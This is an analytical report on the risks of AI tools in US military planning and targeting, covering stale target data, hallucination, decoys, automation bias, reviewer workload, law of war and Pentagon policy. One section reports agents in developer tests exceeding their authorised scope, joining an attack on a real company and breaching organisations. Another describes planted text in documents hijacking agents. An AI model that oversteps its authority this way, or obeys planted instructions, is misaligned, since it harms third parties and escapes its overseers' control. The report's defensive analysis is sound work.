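The Minab strike is the clearest documented case of stale data, but the problem is much wider. The Decoder reports that the main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

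If 2% of buildings change use each year, about 13% of seven-year-old records will be wrong. Records go out of date with or without AI, but AI can put an old one on a target list in minutes, leaving less time for someone to question it.

A person reviewing the list may not be able to tell either. Semafor's *Humans—not AI—are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old and new satellite photos, had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. Software could help by holding back any fixed target without a recent image, or by comparing the record with a public map. Neither requires advanced AI, though someone has to decide how recent the image must be.

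Missing data causes a different kind of error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a scheduling tool that finds two suitable F-35s and two free pilots for a strike, but has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. The mission may fail if the software treats the blank as a "yes", while treating it as a "no" may needlessly rule out qualified pilots. The software should flag the gap so that someone calls the squadron.

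Li and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each problem to test the effect of missing information, and report that performance fell severely. A military test should also score whether the tool flags that information is missing, because a request for the enemy's location is more useful to a planner than a confident guess.

### Invented content

Language models produce plausible text even when they have nothing to base it on. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that in about 1% of the recordings they tested, OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when speakers left long pauses.

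Radio intercepts also contain long silences. At the same 1% rate, 10,000 transcripts would include about 100 with invented speech, and an analyst who read only the text could not tell which ones. Newer programs may do better, but the safeguard is still to keep the recording attached to the transcript and listen to it before acting on an important line.

TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI tools also invented content in military trials. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published how often this happened.

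### Decoys, false signals and planted text

An enemy can create the conditions in which a tool fails. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test of a robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded with tricks that a human guard would have spotted at once. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

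Other deceptions work on people as well. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of US rocket launchers, which Ukrainian officials said had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. This was not an AI failure, since Russian crews apparently saw the copies through drone cameras. But software that recognises launchers by shape could make the same mistake faster and in more places.

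Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it would work better in a large offensive, when vehicles have to move in the open.

False tracking signals can make ships appear to be where they are not. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both still moored in Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. An analyst could catch the error because the webcams were independent of the tracking signals. A system that counted five websites repeating the false track as five separate sources would have rated the false positions as more likely to be correct.

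Adversaries can also deceive these tools with text. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence planted in a document as a command. When Zhan and colleagues tested such attacks in 2024, an agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions 24% of the time. Newer models resist these attacks better, but no developer claims to have solved the problem.

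Ordinary input checks don't stop these attacks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking a document's format or type doesn't show that its content is safe for a model to read. A stronger defence is to limit the damage. If the agent that reads captured documents can't send orders or change the target list, planted text can at worst produce a misleading summary. That can still do harm, so a person should check important claims against the original.

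### Lost networks and computing

Military plans need to account for shared networks failing because of software faults as well as enemy attacks. On 24 July 2025, a fault in Starlink's own software took the satellite internet service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the outage affected the whole front and that units flew combat missions without their usual video feeds.

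A headquarters that loses its connection could fall back on a model small enough to run on a local computer. Li and colleagues tested three such models on a gaming laptop, and all did far worse than the large models. In cities, the small models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the large ones.

Compressing the small models to save memory made them even worse. At the strongest compression, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's recommendations that complied with the laws of war fell from 31% to 7.5%. Most compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds to answer, longer than the researchers' five-second limit. Staff planning the next day's convoys can probably wait that long, though a platoon under fire may not be able to.

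These results are close to a worst case, because the three models have only three to four billion parameters each and two of them date from 2024. A command post with its own server could run a much better model. But a staff should test its actual backup model before relying on it, and decide in advance which jobs to do by hand. A small model may be good enough to search the unit's own files even if nobody should use it to choose targets.

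### How small errors accumulate

An agent that plans a convoy may look up stocks, choose trucks, check roads, book fuel and write the order. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all n steps are right is

P = pⁿ

For a 20-step task, 99% success per step gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the result is only about 36%.

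Checks can raise these figures considerably, for example if each check catches nine in ten errors and never rejects good work, and the agent redoes rejected work until it passes.

| Success per step | No checks | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 90% | 85% |

Checking every step also saves the weaker agent work. It completes the task in about 21 steps on average because it repeats only the step that failed, compared with about 47 steps when a single check at the end forces it to start again after each failure. A final check also can't prevent an early mistake from taking effect, such as sending trucks to the wrong depot.

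The nine-in-ten figure is optimistic if the checker is the same model, because it may make the same mistake again. If the checker catches only half the errors, checking every step raises the weaker agent's success from 36% to about 59%. A second source of data or a solver that adds up fuel is a better check because it is likely to fail in different ways from the model.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Richard and colleagues explain that each step affects the next, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. But errors can also cluster in difficult tasks, in which case the agent completes more tasks than the formula would give. If it gets every step right in the easy half of its tasks and 90% of steps right in the difficult half, its average is still 95% per step, but it would complete about 56% of tasks rather than 36%. Testers should therefore measure how often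 the agent gets the whole task right, and report easy and difficult tasks separately.

### When every headquarters makes the same mistake

Headquarters often check each other's work, which helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two headquarters each misjudge 5% of sites. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge only 0.25% of sites. If both use the same model and the same old record, that figure could be close to 5%, and the second opinion would add almost nothing. An enemy whose decoy fooled one headquarters could then expect it to fool the others.

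Checking a model's answer with another company's model helps less than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A separate data source or an analyst who hasn't seen the model's answer may be a more useful check.

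Updates can spread errors too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Those crashes were obvious, but an update that made a model's judgements about bridges slightly worse might go unnoticed for weeks. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by giving an update to one headquarters first and comparing the results there with those at other headquarters.

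A shared database also lets one correction reach everyone, which might have saved the school in Minab, so the risks of sharing don't mean that every headquarters should build its own system. But relying only on the shared system to check itself is dangerous.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026, advanced agents went beyond their authorised scope in developers' own tests. METR's August report on OpenAI found that about 700 agents in a cyber evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Richard and colleagues see such incidents as signs that AI testing still lacks proper engineering standards.

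The rates in those tests don't apply to military planning. The agents had tools for hacking and tasks that called for it, whereas an agent that drafts supply orders may have neither. But the companies that built the models failed to contain them, so a military buyer shouldn't assume that a written instruction or a supposedly isolated network will contain an agent.

The software can limit the agent's actions. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent has whatever authority its tools give it, even if no commander meant to grant that authority. In one of their examples, a system that can move a maintenance unit can also reassign the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. The software should allow the maintenance move but block the reassignment until a commander approves it.

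### What a sound test programme would include

Testing a planning agent takes more than a set of sample questions. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. One assumption is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. But an agent that keeps notes between tasks can behave differently a month later, even if its model and software version are the same. Their argument is sound in principle, though they ran no experiments and could not see classified test programmes.

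Published US guidance has started to move in this direction. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends treating testing as a process that begins early in a system's life rather than a single event. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers more detailed advice. Its subjects include data validation, artificial data and how much of a model testers can see, according to the outline in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025).

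| Part of a sound test | What testers would do | Published practice |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic and degraded data | Use the unit's own messy files, then delete, age and contradict some reports | Guidance covers data quality, but the best-known planning trial used data that the supplier had cleaned |
| Active opponent | Pay a team to build decoys, plant text and cut the network | No public account of an opponent in the main planning trials |
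| Human baseline | Give experienced staff the same problems and their usual tools | The Air Force compares people with machines, but often on unfamiliar problems |
| Scoring by consequence | Count a strike on a hospital as far worse than a misspelt call sign | Published scores mostly give the share of acceptable plans |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after every update, and at set dates for agents with memory | Retesting follows declared software releases |
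| Monitoring in use | Recheck a random sample of outputs every week | Better developed for changes in data than for changes in an agent's behaviour |

How testers score answers affects which model they buy. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A test that counted only correct answers would favour o4-mini. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The penalty should be larger still in a headquarters, where a wrong coordinate can do far more harm than a blank.

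Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a tool makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need to see it complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without one. Checking whether an update made the tool noticeably worse takes fewer problems. If the share of sound plans fell from 97% to 90%, testing each version on about 190 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A command could keep a few hundred problems secret for this purpose, so that suppliers can't train their models on them.

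No practical test can cover everything an agent might do, so Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims. The claim "this tool plans road convoys of up to 40 trucks in this region" is much easier to test than "this tool plans logistics". Narrow uses also make mistakes easier to see. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle-network programmes, said restricted uses let operators keep a good sense of what the results should look like. Test results should also have an expiry date, with a named person responsible for renewing them.

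This testing takes people, and in May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 staff to about 46. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes the reform as an attempt to reduce bureaucracy and make testing more agile. A smaller office could still set standards, but it would struggle to retest hundreds of frequently updated tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose teams at the combatant commands to help with data and evaluation. These teams could run the weekly checks on the data that staffs use, but they should also send the results to someone outside the command, because a headquarters that likes its new tool may be slow to report that the tool has got worse.

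## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

No test programme will find every error, so armed forces also rely on a person to approve what the software recommends. Suppose the software identifies a launcher at a port and recommends a strike. To check that recommendation, the reviewer needs time to open the image, enough knowledge to tell a launcher from a crane truck, some information from another source, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the reviewer's signature records who approved the strike but isn't evidence that anyone checked it.

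A reviewer's authority to reject a system's output is easy to overlook. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Despite substantial evidence that the accounts were wrong, the people who could have stopped the prosecutions trusted the system.

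### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how an organisation can encourage operators to trust automation too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews misidentified and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm each engagement, and the operator approved the mistaken one.

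*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured reliance on advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They were then shown an answer, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their own. Participants with the least background in AI switched after 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with some background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%.

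Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence. That fits the curve, but some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. The result shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, comes closer to measuring that. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested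 advisers.

The difference is large, but it may not come from military training. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but can't rule out other differences. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

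A more accurate tool can make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The better tool may still be safer overall. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 40 errors per 1,000 recommendations get through. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and complacent reviewers catch only 20% of its errors, 16 get through.

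### Trusting it too little

People also reject machine output that is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found a similar distrust among Israeli personnel, whom it tested on a replica of a real targeting system. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 participants. It reports strong aversion to the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and less aversion when the system gave explanations. Commanders may want extra caution about such strikes, and explanations that lead people to accept more recommendations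 help only if the recommendations are good.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report even more distrust, with both cadets and civilians rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of all the rounds analysed. This is almost certainly an overestimate. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who had already given the right answer seems to count as rejecting advice that agreed with them. The paper says it kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it seems to have kept nearly all of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice. There should have been about 524 of these, and the paper analyses 516.

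In another experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 Australian officer cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger who might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The cadets seem to have relied on their own judgment of what they saw, though an experiment with 81 people could have missed a small effect.

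A planner who sees only an icon on a map can't do that. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they saw less of the aircraft or had less time. Relying more on advice is sensible when you can't see well, but it also makes wrong advice more dangerous.

Experience can also increase distrust. Hood (2023) found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Horowitz (2026) describes "trust gaps", periods when a technology has improved but its users still distrust it. A headquarters that abandoned an early version of Maven might therefore ignore a much better one.

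### Can experts check a language model's work?

Reviewing a ten-page plan is harder than identifying aircraft, which is a simple task with one right answer. There doesn't seem to be a published randomised trial of officers reviewing plans written by a language model.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten experts judged fake reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as real ones. The sample was very small and the fakes were designed to deceive, but the result is still a reason not to assume that experts will recognise false text.

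Studies of doctors provide better evidence, although doctors work under different conditions. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary resources, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors working with AI didn't necessarily beat AI alone.

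A person and a model together can do worse than the model alone, because the person sometimes overrules good advice. That doesn't justify removing the reviewer, because an average score can hide a few disastrous errors. A reviewer who catches those may be worth having even if the average falls slightly.

### From 288 seconds to 29

Even good reviewers need time to catch errors. Ten reviewers working an eight-hour day can spend 4.8 minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations, or about 29 seconds on each of 10,000. If a proper check takes half an hour, they can do only 160 a day.

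Suppose 3% of the recommendations are wrong.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors that pass among 1,000 recommendations | Errors that pass among 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 30 |
| 60% | 12 | 120 |
| 20% | 24 | 240 |

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when they have 288 seconds per recommendation and 60% when they have 29. Ten times as many recommendations would then produce 40 times as many undetected errors. The real detection rates for military planners are unknown and would vary with the task, since a reviewer might need only ten seconds to see that a convoy route crosses a lake.

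Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 9,700 sound recommendations and 60% of the 300 faulty ones, they turn down 485 sound recommendations and 180 faulty ones. A commander who sees that most refusals were mistaken may press the reviewers to approve more. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement can become a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

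Israel's Lavender database is the most cited example. CIGI's *AI at War* repeats *+972 Magazine*'s report that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that staff often approved a target in under 20 seconds, and that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds each, ten reviewers could review all 37,000 in less than three days.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They say, citing later Washington Post reporting, that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, slower reviewers applying the same rules would have approved many of the same people as targets. More time helps only if the rules allow reviewers to reject doubtful cases.

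### Does using AI weaken planning skill?

Reviewers who can't make plans themselves will struggle to spot a bad one. In trials with US Army staff, described in Military Strategy Magazine, language models were unreliable at calculation and geography and had poor long-term memory. Newer models with proper tools may do better, but planners still need to be able to check distances and fuel themselves.

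Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is only a correlation, and people who are weaker at critical thinking may be more inclined to hand their thinking to AI.

A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared doctors' results in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the clinics introduced the technology. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

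The clearest causal evidence comes from a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice, but when they lost access to it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

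Those students were still learning a skill, so the result is more worrying for junior officers than for a colonel with 20 years' experience. Junior officers might never learn to build a plan if software always supplies the first draft. In experienced people, some skills may fade faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Most could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study had no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show that automation caused these problems, but the mental tasks the pilots struggled with are much closer to planning than steering is.

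Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral deskilling", the concern that soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software will lose the ability to make them. Their experiment didn't test this, and the argument rests mainly on an analogy with other skills that fade without practice.

### Smaller headquarters are harder to find

If software can do much of a staff's routine work, commanders can cut the staff. This would save salaries, but the stronger military reason is that a smaller command post can hide and move more easily. A large one has many vehicles, generators and radios, and an enemy can find it with drones or by its radio emissions. War on the Rocks recommends cutting the people who gather data and prepare briefings while keeping experienced officers who can challenge the software's results.

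But spare people let a headquarters keep working after losses. Imagine a staff of 12 with two people in each of six specialties. If it loses three people at random, there is a 27% chance that at least one specialty has nobody left. If a staff of 60 with ten people in each specialty also loses a quarter of its people at random, that chance is almost zero.

That comparison favours the large staff when only some people are lost, as with illness or a few casualties. If a missile would destroy the whole headquarters, being hard to find matters more than having spare people inside it. Splitting a large staff between several sites could provide both advantages, but only while the sites can communicate.

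A small staff may also depend completely on its software. When the network fails, 12 people have to do by hand what 60 once did, and they may be out of practice. Decoys and false signals are a problem even when the network works, because fewer people are available to question a strange result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate the people and time that judgement still needs. Cutting the ten reviewers to five would reduce the time available to review each of 1,000 recommendations from 288 seconds to 144.

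War on the Rocks proposes testing the idea in one headquarters first. The test should count errors caught as well as hours saved, and should include days without the network.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some of the best experimental support is for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Reviewers who work this way may still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which AI helped doctors whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave their own.

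All the participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The error rates might have been higher if they had seen the AI's answer first, as users do when Maven draws a box around a possible target. But making an independent judgement first can take as long as doing the whole task. Users may also dislike it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

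The evidence on showing sources and explanations is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A link to the satellite image behind a launcher icon should therefore help reviewers catch errors, but a page of fluent reasoning about why the enemy would put a launcher there may make a wrong answer more convincing.

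Seeded errors are mistakes that supervisors insert to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly project false weapons into X-ray images of bags. Seeding makes errors less rare, which should keep reviewers alert. The evidence for this comes mainly from visual searches. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Seeding also measures reviewers' performance, since 100 seeded errors would show the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. The system must remove every seeded error before anyone can act on it.

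A separate checking team, such as a second headquarters, helps most if it has different information. People who share the same room, stress and expectations may well make the same mistake. Several qualified sailors normally help identify an aircraft on an AEGIS ship, but the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Regular practice without AI is sensible, but there is little direct evidence on how much of it planners need. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A headquarters could plan one exercise a month without AI and compare the results over a year. If planning got slower or the plans got worse, its staff would need more practice.

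Reviewers could spend more time on grave decisions by spending less on the others. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations could kill civilians. Giving each of those five minutes would leave about 15 seconds for each of the rest, which might be enough to check a routine supply request but not to check another target. Deciding which cases are grave is harder. The school in Minab was listed as a military site, so a rule that reserved careful review for schools and hospitals would have missed it. Every strike on a building should therefore get the slower review, even if that means striking fewer targets a day.

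## Who sets the rules, and who answers for the result?

Commanders decide whether a reviewer gets five minutes or 15 seconds per target, and few written rules limit that choice. Most rules specific to military AI cover weapons that pick their own targets. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software the staff used, but its main treaties were written decades before that software existed.

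### Where the weapons directive stops

The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. Under the directive, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

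The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that books convoy trucks, or Maven when it lists targets for an officer to approve. The boundary is less clear for software inside a weapon. The directive's second category, semi-autonomous weapons, includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator. The directive therefore covers target recognition built into a missile launcher, but probably not the same software running in a headquarters.

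CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This would cover Maven if a commander told it to strike everything it rated above 90% as a launcher, but not if an officer approved each strike, even after a 20-second glance. The paper also proposes covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", a much broader category that could include a program that books fuel for bombers.

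In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check.

The memorandum covers all AI in national security, including planning tools. Agencies must test their systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. But it sets no error rate or minimum review, and nobody outside the government can enforce it in court. Its sentence on commanders' accountability concerns Americans' civil liberties and privacy, not mistaken strikes. Even on civil liberties and privacy, the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails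 on AI* (2026).

A more specific rule took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. The rule applies to planning software as well as weapons, but it wouldn't catch an outdated record in a target database.

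Military doctrine may be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April but did not release. The guidance describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply describes current practice, so it may not contradict the guidance, which describes the future.

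### Precautions before an attack

The main treaty on precautions is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must call off the attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

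What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so better software can make the duty more demanding. An officer who can call up last week's satellite image in ten seconds will find it hard to argue that checking it wasn't feasible.

The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt. At Minab, a warning that the target record was severely outdated should have created such doubt. If senior commanders bypassed such warnings, as Cohen's sources say, the strike would be much harder to defend as an honest mistake.

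### Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to software, which can't commit a crime. If a language model reports a launcher that doesn't exist, an officer approves a strike on it in good faith and 20 civilians die, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, because a war crime generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness.

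The case is stronger against a commander who knew that the tool mislabelled four objects in ten and still allowed only 20 seconds for each review. Test results and software logs therefore matter legally, because they can show what the commander knew.

A state is responsible for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty, but victims can rarely make it pay. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the AEGIS system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. Victims of a planning tool's mistake would probably face the same obstacle in US courts, whether they sued the government or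 the supplier.

That leaves internal investigation and discipline as the most likely route, and these can happen entirely in secret.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 to make the military an "AI-first" force. Under the strategy, the Pentagon should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Officials had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which here mainly means freedom from ideological tuning, and 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. A new board could waive requirements that don't come from statute.

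Hegseth accepted that this carried risks. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. The strategy applies this rule both to tools that draft job descriptions, where it may be reasonable, and to tools that rank targets, where it is a poor rule. Thirty days is enough to run a few hundred test problems on a new model, but perhaps not to rule out rare, serious errors.

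The strategy also expanded the term "responsible AI", which had referred to the Pentagon's limits on itself, to also cover its refusal to accept limits from suppliers. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for its own use of AI, and in 2022 it followed them with a plan containing 64 lines of work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new strategy "clarified" that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles remain part of the Pentagon's guidance.

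### Three people for 378 uses

GAO published its review of this policy on 14 October 2026. By February the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, though one "use" can be anything from a small experiment to a platform like Maven. GAO looked at ten cases in more detail, including automatic target recognition and agents, and reported missing requirements and gaps in monitoring.

The Chief Digital and AI Office is in charge of both spreading AI through the Pentagon and overseeing its responsible use, though individual services and agencies do most of the practical work. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the Pentagon's research chief, so anyone there who wants to stop a tool now has to go through an extra layer of management.

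Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the unit overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 uses of AI. The unit doesn't review every use itself, but three people would struggle even to track whether others had.

GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define roles and how often officials meet in the forum where they discuss these problems. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations that it had not yet completed. The Pentagon had only partly agreed with one of these, which was to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and said that it needed more money. It promised to code the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further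 information.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the Pentagon demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

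On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk.

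The Iran war began a day later, while Claude was still part of Maven. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. At the end of the month the Pentagon was still using Claude in the bombing campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

The Pentagon argued that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, and that a private company shouldn't decide which operations go ahead. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with AI's ability to turn scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

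Neither limit would have stopped Claude from ranking targets or comparing courses of action for a person to approve. If the Pentagon had accepted both, its staff could still have planned the Minab strike in the same way.

### Two statutes, two rulings

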